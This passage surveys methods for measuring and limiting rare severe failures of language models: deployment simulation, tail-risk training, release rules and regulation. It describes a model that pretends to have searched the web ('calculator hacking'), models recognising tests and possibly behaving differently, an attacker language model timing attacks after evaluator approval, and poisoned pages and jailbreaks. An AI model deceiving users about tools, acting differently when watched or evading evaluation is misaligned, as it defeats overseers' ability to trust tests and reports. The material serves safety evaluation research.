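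*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* argues that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every prompt distribution of the kind the paper uses. That is a reasonable goal, but a tester can check only some of those distributions.

### Simulating a release with real conversations

OpenAI tests a new model on prompts as close as possible to those it will receive. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with recent ChatGPT conversations from which software has removed identifying details. They pick user messages at random, keep the conversation up to that point, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of replies with each kind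 is their forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, they run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

The study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, predicted the direction correctly in seven.

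The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.75. On a logarithmic scale, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91, but this overstates the method's accuracy because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the nine types of disallowed content in the GPT-5.4 forecast, the correlation was about 0.92, and reusing the rates from GPT-5.2 would have given about 0.88. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no better on average than assuming no change. But it did better for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

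The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, which ruled out unrealistic prompts as a cause. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

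This suggests that changes in prompts from one release to the next have a modest effect. With older prompts, taken from WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose to a factor of 2.44, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better only 64% of the time. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

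Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and online services that may have changed. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a language model simulated the tools' responses, and a second model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. The second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

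Even with realistic prompts, a simulation can miss rare failures if its sample is too small. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The search for entirely new kinds of misbehaviour was even less sensitive. For GPT-5.4, it covered about 700,000 real conversations and relied on the assumption that reviewers would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, so it could rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. A failure just below that limit would happen nearly 30 times a day in a service with a million conversations a day.

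The ChatGPT data also leave out temporary chats, business accounts and access through OpenAI's programming interface. Someone planning to misuse a model may well prefer one of those.

### Why an attacker isn't a random draw

Attackers deliberately send dangerous prompts because they work, whereas ordinary users send them by chance. In the example with two kinds of prompt, an attacker who discovers the rare kind can send only that kind and get a failure rate of 10%, about 90,000 times the average for ordinary users. The attacker's chances depend on how hard such a prompt is to find, and the developer learns little about that from knowing that only one prompt in 100,000 is of this kind.

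If the developer blocks one kind of prompt, attackers look for another, so a success rate measured before the fix may not apply afterwards. Feng and colleagues model a simpler tactic, retrying the same request. A forecast can allow for retries because the attacker's method stays the same.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses an attacker who can choose when to act, such as someone able to alter the messages that an AI agent receives from its tools. The attacker waits until an evaluator approves the system, then attacks. Some car makers did something similar with software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

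Suppose the evaluator approves an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ and then stops inspecting it for H tasks. Let v be the chance of a failure per task under attack, and p the chance without one. During the test, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so the chance of approval is the same. After approval, each task adds v − p expected failures. The attacker therefore causes an expected number of extra failures of at least

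H × (v − p) × (1 − γ).

With a 95% chance of approval, 1,000 tasks, v = 50% and p = 0, the formula gives 475 extra failures. It doesn't include the number of tests, so a million clean results give no more protection than 40, as long as the evaluator still approves unattacked systems just as often.

The short proof depends mostly on its conditions. The attacker must know when approval happens and keep access afterwards, and the evaluator must not inspect the system again or withdraw approval. Singh tested whether an attacker needs to know when approval happens. A language model, gpt-5.6-luna, controlled an attack on a simulated banking agent and received only a noisy signal before each task. The signal was "review" 80% of the time during the test and 20% of the time afterwards.

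On average, the controller put the chance that the test was over at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. In the eight tasks after approval, it caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the signal was random. Some tasks had no usable outcome, and if all of them are counted against the informed controller, the difference falls from 0.67 to 0.28, which could be chance. But the difference was 0.93 in the last 46 sets of runs, which had no missing outcomes after approval. This is fairly good evidence that hiding the end of a test doesn't fully protect the evaluator.

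Continued monitoring changes the conditions of the proof. In another experiment, a monitor permanently stopped the agent once violations became too frequent. Violations fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per run of 24 tasks, although the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. But the agent completed an average of only 12.2 tasks before the run ended. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, those 12.2 tasks would have contained about six violations, so stopping early accounts for most of the improvement and the attacker's greater caution accounts for the rest. As Singh points out, a monitor that reacts to violations can't prevent the first one, which may be irreversible.

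### Developers' reports of zero

Singh also examined how AI developers report results of zero or nearly zero, looking for one public document for each of eight developers from January 2025 to August 2026. Three of the selected claims included a count. The last column in this table adds the 95% upper limit for each count, calculated in the same way as for any clean result.

| Model | Reported result | What counts as one trial | Upper limit |
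|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0 of 10 | One run at a single task | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | One challenge, with 30 attempts | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | One hacking challenge, with 5 to 30 attempts | 21% |

Of the three limits, the first concerns further runs at the same task. The other two concern the share of similar challenges that the model could solve, and they are valid only if the developer's challenges are a random sample of such challenges. Many attempts at each challenge don't increase the sample size, just as repeated responses to one prompt don't.

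The claims selected for Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not include the number of trials. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of self-harm failures for Phi-4-Mini. Zero failures in 20 responses would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and zero in 20,000 with a rate of up to 0.015%. A rounded 0% might also include a few failures. Singh found no suitable document from Mistral.

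The audit is too small to show how often developers leave out the number of trials. It deliberately looked for results near zero, used one document per developer, and didn't establish whether the developers' other reports included the missing numbers. It does show that a zero is hard to interpret without knowing the number and kind of trials behind it.

### Should testers search for the worst case instead?

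One could argue that testers should search for the worst failures instead of estimating how often severe ones happen. A red team that finds the dangerous drug questions learns more than a tester who draws 10,000 ordinary prompts and probably sees none, and the developer can then try to fix the problem. For some harms, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a single determined attacker may be the main concern, and the failure rate among ordinary users is nearly irrelevant.

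A search finds failures but doesn't measure how likely they are. The number it finds depends on the searchers' skill and when they stop. With enough effort, they may find failures in nearly every model, and the results then don't separate a model that fails on one strange string of characters from one that fails on everyday medical questions. A search for dangerous prompts can also miss rare responses, so *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* calls for evaluations to cover both.

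A third option is to measure how much work an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports the computing an attacker needs to reach a 50% risk of an unsafe response. Two versions of one model had similar attack success rates, but one took about 11 trillion more operations to reach 50% risk. The computing needed depends on the attack as well as the model. Against GCG, an automated attack that adds a computed string of text to a request, the original Qwen3-4B never reached 50%, while a version with extra safety training reached it after 233 trillion operations.

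A developer can compare the effort needed to find a failure with the effort likely attackers would be willing to make, although this isn't a probability either. The best measure depends on who would cause the harm. Developers can estimate how often accidental failures would occur on realistic prompts, but for deliberate misuse they need to search for failures and record how much effort the search took. Most public chatbots face both risks. Williams and colleagues likewise present their simulation as an addition to stress tests, not a replacement.

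### When the model recognises the test

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails in 1% of the conversations it treats as real and never fails in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, its measured failure rate is 0.01%. If it also treats 5% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in use is 0.95%, or 95 times as high. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

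Models can often easily recognize tests. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". For simulated conversations, the share identified as tests and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real conversations.

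Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test, although recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves differently because of it. The publication Transformer quotes the testing organisation Apollo on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which showed higher rates of test awareness. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

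### Many failures at once

Even an exact average can hide the chance that many failures happen together. Suppose two services each run a million sessions a day. In the first, each session fails independently with a probability of one in a million. In the second, a shared fault on one day in 1,000 makes 1,000 randomly chosen sessions fail. Both services average one failure a day.

| Daily total | Independent failures | Shared fault |
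|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 100 or more | about 4 in 10¹⁵⁹ | 0.1% |
| Expected shortfall at 99.9% | 5.7 | 1,000 |

The service with the shared fault looks safer on most days because nothing goes wrong, but on its worst days it has about 175 times as many failures as the other service. This difference matters most when failures that happen together do more harm than the same number spread out over time, for instance if 1,000 at once would overwhelm the people who have to deal with them.

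No statistic for single responses can distinguish the two services. A session has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in either service, so if the failures are equally severe, the mean, the exceedance probability and the expected shortfall per session are the same for both. The services differ in the last row of the table because that row treats a whole day as one outcome.

Even a million test sessions on one day would almost certainly miss the shared fault, because there is a 99.9% chance that it is absent that day. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3,000 independent days without the fault, or more than eight years, to show that it occurs on fewer than one day in 1,000.

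Language models can fail together for many reasons. Millions of people may use the same model, so a bad update can affect all of them at once. Many agents may read the same web page containing hidden instructions. A jailbreak posted online can change the mix of prompts and cause failures in thousands of sessions on the same day.

Using several models doesn't guarantee that their failures are independent. If a main model and a backup each fail on one prompt in 1,000, both fail on one in a million when their failures are independent, but on one in 1,000 when they fail on the same prompts. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested three models on the same 480 adversarial prompts and found that 64.8% of their responses overall were unsafe. If their failures had been independent, all three would be expected to fail together on at most 27% of the prompts, or about 131. They failed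 together on 200. A single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the main scoring, so shared scoring errors may explain part of the excess.

Testers can create a shared fault on purpose, for example by giving the same poisoned web page to 1,000 agents with different tasks, and count how many fail. This would show how far one fault could spread, but estimating how often such a fault will occur requires other evidence, such as records of past updates and attacks.

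## How could limits on the tail be used in training and release decisions?

A developer can limit harm when training a model, when choosing its instructions or filtering its responses, and when deciding whether to release it. Common training methods limit average harm, but researchers have now developed methods for each of these stages that limit the tail.

### Limits on average cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model to score how helpful a response is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is. Harmful responses get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The original aim was to make a chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues limited the expected cost instead:

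maximize E[reward], subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a margin that the developer chooses. Very safe responses can then offset harmful ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a multiple of the harm scores' standard deviation to their average. This penalizes a model for uneven scores, even when the unevenness comes from unusually safe responses.

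*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a new model's harm scores with a reference model's. It records the improvement at each quantile where the new model's score is lower, and requires the average improvement to reach a set amount. The developer can weight all quantiles equally or count only the highest, which corresponds to expected shortfall.

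The version with equal weights is weaker than it looks because it ignores every quantile where the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 0, and the new model's cost is −11 in 99% of responses and 1,000 in the other 1%. With the worse quantiles counted as zero, the average improvement is 10.89, which passes the limit of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. Their proof of a safety gain requires the ignored losses to vanish, but the limit doesn't ensure this.

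In tests on a three-billion-parameter model, the expected-shortfall version lowered the tail cost compared with Safe RLHF and raised the share of responses judged safe from 93% to 97%. Its average cost was higher, possibly because its safe responses had less strongly negative costs, which would raise the average without adding harm. The evidence for better safety is modest because the cost model used in training also scored the responses. On a separate set of harmful prompts, another judge preferred this version's responses 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Those figures varied by about seven percentage points between training runs.

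### Limiting the share of examples that get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab argue that a low mean can hide large degradation, so they limit how often large degradation happens. Let Δ be the fall in the log-probability of the desired safe response to one safety example. Their chance constraint lets Δ exceed a threshold τ in at most a share α of the examples. They set τ = 0.1 and α = 5%, so at most one safe response in 20 may become more than about 10% less likely.

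Training can't use this count directly. A small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that is never lower:

average of max(1 + s(Δ − τ), 0) ≤ α, where s is the slope of the ramp.

An example exactly at the threshold counts as 1, and an example above it counts as more. If these values average at most α, the share of examples above the threshold must also be at most α.

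In the main experiments s is 10, so 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) simplifies to 10Δ. The method therefore keeps the average of max(Δ, 0) at or below 0.005. This is still a limit on an average, but it is strict and doesn't let improvements offset losses. Dividing by 5% gives

average of max(Δ, 0)/0.05 ≤ 0.1.

The left side is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for expected shortfall at 95%, with the trial threshold *a* set to 0. Expected shortfall is the minimum of that expression over all *a*, so it can't exceed 0.1 either. The ramp therefore limits both how many examples cross the threshold and how bad the worst 5% are on average.

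Write g for the average ramp value minus α, so that g must stay at or below zero. At each training step, the method takes the ordinary direction −∇L, where L is the error on the new task, and checks whether it would raise g too quickly. If it would, the method uses the closest direction d that satisfies ∇g · d = −κg, where κ is a positive constant:

d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L)/‖∇g‖².

Substituting d into the condition confirms the value of λ. The correction removes only the part of the step that conflicts with the limit, but it roughly doubles the time per step. The guarantee holds only with exact values of g and its gradient, but each step estimates both from ten safety examples, so the model can breach the limit by chance.

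The experiments used two Qwen models and one Llama model, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each on safe responses, then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, classify news or solve school mathematics problems. In the main tests, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with harmful answers, which is a far heavier attack than most developers would meet by accident. A classifier then estimated the probability that each response to 700 other harmful prompts was harmful. This table shows the smaller Qwen model after training on film reviews:

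| Method | Responses flagged as harmful | 90th percentile of harm probability | 99th percentile | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 0.738 | 0.961 | 94.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.890 | 0.992 | 97.3% |
| SafeLoRA, a rival defence | 36.3% | 0.721 | 0.970 | 95.2% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 0.726 | 0.947 | 95.7% |

The chance constraint clearly prevented most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, but its lead over SafeLoRA is small. On the larger Qwen model, SafeLoRA and another defence, AsFT, had lower 90th percentiles than the chance constraint on all three tasks. The main results provide no evidence about Llama's tail. They give only its median, because the higher percentiles were close to 1 under every method.

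A better reason to use the method is that it leaves the model more room to learn than SafeLoRA does. On mathematics, the smaller Qwen model reached 26.7% accuracy with the chance constraint and 13.5% with SafeLoRA, with almost the same share of responses flagged. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 63.3% accuracy, but 63.7% of its responses were flagged.

It's unclear how much of this comes from limiting the tail, because the main comparison doesn't include the same algorithm with a limit on the plain average. Raising the permitted share α from 1% to 20% moved the 90th percentile only from 0.704 to 0.730. The limit is also set relative to the starting model, so it can't correct harmful behaviour that model already has. For Llama, the initial training on safe responses had raised the share flagged as harmful from 55.3% to 78.6%.

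### Training on expected shortfall

A developer can also train a model to improve its worst responses directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that maximizes the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt. Earlier methods needed a separate model for each α. This method trains one model that takes α as an input, so a medical service could choose a small α and a creative writing service a large one.

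In the main results, which are for a model with only 70 million parameters, training for the tail reduced toxicity mainly in the worst responses. When the tail-trained model continued possibly toxic sentence openings, its worst 20% of responses had an average toxicity of 0.105 out of 1. The figure was 0.292 for a model trained on the worst 90%, which is close to training on the average. Over the worst 80% of responses, the averages were much closer, at 0.083 and 0.094.

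The smallest α in training was 10%, so these results don't show that the method works for failures as rare as one in 10,000. The objective also takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 always gets a disastrous answer, it has only a ten-thousandth of the weight in that average.

The main drawback of training on expected shortfall is that it needs a lot of data. In the standard method, only the worst responses in a batch affect the update. *Return Capping* (2025) notes that with a 5% tail, training discards 95% of what it samples. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the loss of efficiency as a factor of 1/α, where α is the fraction of responses in the tail. That factor is 20 for a 5% tail and 10,000 for a tail of one in 10,000. A model can also fail to learn from good responses, because responses outside the tail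 don't affect the update. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls this "blindness to success", a term from earlier work.

Yes/no harm labels make the problem worse. The gradient vanishes if more than 5% of a batch is harmful, because the worst 5% all have the same label, and it also vanishes if none of the batch is harmful. For a failure with a probability of one in 10,000, about 90% of batches of 1,000 responses contain no examples of it. Importance sampling could recover the lost efficiency, but only for failures that the sampling source can produce.

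### Choosing instructions or a filter with a guarantee

Changing a model's instructions takes less computation than retraining it. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose among several candidate sets of instructions. The developer tests each set on the same sample of user requests and computes an upper confidence bound on a chosen statistic, such as the mean, value at risk or expected shortfall. The developer keeps only the sets whose bound is below a chosen limit, then picks the most helpful one. With a stated probability, usually 95%, every set kept meets the limit.

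One test compared 20 candidates on 3,500 requests. The limit required at least 92.5% of replies to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower. The most helpful candidate broke the limit on new requests, while the one chosen by the method met it.

To guarantee with 95% confidence that less than 7.5% of replies are too toxic, a tester who checks 3,500 replies can find no more than about 236 that are. If the rate were exactly 7.5%, the tester would expect 262 or 263. If the tester is choosing among 20 candidates and divides the 5% chance of error equally among them, the limit falls only to about 218. But the guarantee doesn't restrict how toxic the remaining 7.5% may be, and in a service with a million replies a day, that is 75,000 replies.

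The guarantee also requires the test requests to come from the same distribution as future ones. Zollo and colleagues offer a correction for developers who have unscored examples of the new requests. It estimates how much more common each kind of request has become and resamples the old data to match. When they moved from ordinary requests to deliberately harmful ones, the uncorrected upper bound on median toxicity failed narrowly, at 0.00078 against a true value of 0.00083. The corrected bound held but was 0.0154, about 19 times the true value. This test used the median, and a tail statistic would depend on far fewer of the resampled requests.

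*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to filter a model's responses without changing the model or its instructions. An automated judge scores each response, and the system samples again until one scores below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, people rate several responses to each of a set of prompts. For each possible cutoff, the method takes the worst human rating among the responses to each prompt that would pass, then computes the expected shortfall of these ratings across prompts. It chooses the highest cutoff at which an upper confidence bound on expected shortfall stays within the limit.

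The judge's scores needn't match human ratings for the guarantee to hold. A poor judge only makes the filter reject more responses, which takes more computing. In tests with Llama 2 7B, the method kept expected shortfall near or below its target at levels from 50% to 90%. These tests used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters, so they confirm that the statistics work but not that the results match real people's judgments. A system can meet any limit by refusing every request, so developers also need to measure helpfulness.

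The main version's guarantee is exact only as the number of rated prompts grows without limit, so with a finite sample the upper bound can be too low when failures are rare. Suppose all 6,000 prompts in the calibration set draw responses rated 0. The estimated expected shortfall and its standard error are then zero, so the upper bound is zero too. But by the rule of three, up to one prompt in 2,000 could still draw a response with the maximum rating of 1, in which case the true expected shortfall at 99.9% would be 0.5.

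Chen and colleagues compare their method with stricter ones that are valid for any sample size. With 6,000 prompts, the simplest of these assigns the maximum rating to roughly the worst 1.8% of cases, so it can't give a useful bound on expected shortfall at 99%, which is the average over the worst 1%.

### What a complete release rule would look like

Abhishek and colleagues suggest a simple rule for choosing models: accept only those whose expected shortfall at 95% is within a stated tolerance. A tolerance of 4 would accept five of the 11 models in their study, but a limit of 0.6 on mean log-risk would accept the same five. The rule also doesn't allow for chance, although Abhishek and colleagues do recommend sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them strictly.

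A more complete rule for accidental harm might read as follows:

- Threshold: a response is severe if following it could plausibly kill or permanently injure someone.
- Level: at most one response in 10,000 may be severe.
- Confidence: the test must support this limit with 95% confidence.
- Prompts: the tester draws them at random from recent conversations, with no more than one per user, and samples one response to each.
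- Judge: an automated judge must catch at least 90% of severe responses, and people read everything it flags.

If the rule allows no confirmed failures, it takes about 33,000 responses, which is the rule of three adjusted for the judge's missed cases. But a developer with a much safer model would often fail by bad luck. Allowing up to two failures takes about 70,000 responses and makes the test fairer:

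| True share of severe responses | Chance of passing, no failures allowed | Chance of passing, up to two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 97% |
| 1 in a million | 97% | over 99.9% |

At one cent per response, the larger test costs $700. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, people must read about 70 false alarms. The tester also needs evidence that the judge catches at least 90% of severe cases. If the judge catches all of 29 known severe responses, the tester can be 95% confident of this, provided those responses resemble the failures the model would produce. Since each of the two checks has a 5% chance of error, the overall confidence is about 90%. Raising it to 95% takes about 80,000 test responses and 36 known severe ones, all of which the judge must catch.

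The level of the limit affects the cost of testing far more. A limit of one severe response in 10,000 would still allow 100 a day in a service that gets a million prompts a day. Testing for a limit of one a day would take about seven million responses and $70,000, and someone would have to read 7,000 false alarms. Estimating expected shortfall precisely as well would also be expensive. If one response in 10,000 is severe, getting within 20% takes about 96 severe responses, which means nearly a million test responses.

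Deliberate misuse would still need a separate test.

### What developers, laws and insurers use

The developers' results described so far are mostly rates and counts. None is an expected shortfall or a stated limit on the probability of a severe outcome.

Developers' safety frameworks rely more on capability thresholds than on tail limits. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires stronger safeguards once a model has capabilities that could lead to such harm, but doesn't set an acceptable annual probability for it. A capability threshold is closer to a worst-case test, because it concerns what someone can get a model to do if they try hard. That suits deliberate misuse but doesn't show how often a model will cause harm by accident.

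Laws also define catastrophe by size. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a leading AI model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law sets the threshold u but no numerical limit on the exceedance probability P(X > u). Ten separate incidents that each injured 40 people would all fall below the threshold.

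The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to define their own risk tiers based on capabilities. They may add risk estimates, and they can express the probability and severity of harm in numbers or words. A developer could therefore use a tail statistic to comply, but the code doesn't require one.

Insurers could in principle draw the same exceedance curves for AI losses as for storms. They would need records or simulations of total yearly losses, including years when one fault affects many customers at once. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) instead proposes pricing each action of an AI agent. Before the agent issues a refund or deletes data, software compares the action with a safe alternative, such as asking a person for approval. It then deducts a toll for the extra risk from a fixed reserve. If the reserve can't cover the toll, the agent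 must take the safe alternative.

Chen tested this in four settings, including a database and airline customer service records. The reserve needed to allow half the agents' authority to act varied by a factor of 22 between settings. This is a research proposal and doesn't show how insurers price AI today. The accuracy of its tolls depends on the accuracy of the loss estimates used to set them.

### Can developers meet a tail limit without reducing harm?

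A limit on a quantile doesn't restrict how severe the failures beyond that quantile can be. Suppose a rule requires the 99% value at risk to be at most 5. A model that gives a response of severity 6 in 2% of cases fails, while one that gives a response of severity 1,000 in 0.9% of cases passes. Training that rewards helpfulness subject to such a limit provides no incentive to make the worst 1% of responses less severe, and may make them more severe if that raises the reward.

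Chen and colleagues use this argument to support expected shortfall, which would be 6 for the first model and 900 for the second. The experimental support for it is weak. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, the version that limited a single quantile had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF and was not clearly better even at that quantile. But its results varied widely across only three training runs, and the other judge preferred its responses slightly more often than Safe RLHF's.

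Expected shortfall only partly closes the loophole. A model with a severity of 1,000 in one response in 20,000 has an expected shortfall of 5 at the 99% level, so it would pass a limit of 5. A regulator who considers such a response intolerable needs a separate limit on the probability that severity exceeds, say, 500.

A developer could also dilute the test with easy prompts. Suppose 10% of responses have a severity of 10 and the rest are harmless, so the mean is 1 and the expected shortfall at 99% is 10. Adding nine harmless prompts for every original one cuts the mean to 0.1 but leaves expected shortfall at 10. Adding 99 for every original one cuts the mean to 0.01 and expected shortfall to 1. Moderate dilution affects expected shortfall less than the mean, but a rule still has to specify where the prompts come from.

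Repeated testing creates another loophole. A model exactly at the limit passes a 95% test 5% of the time. If a developer makes trivial changes and tests 14 versions on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. Zollo and colleagues' guarantee covers all the candidates together, so it closes this loophole if the developer declares every candidate in advance. For a release rule, an outside body could record every attempt and keep the test prompts and the final judge separate from those used in training.
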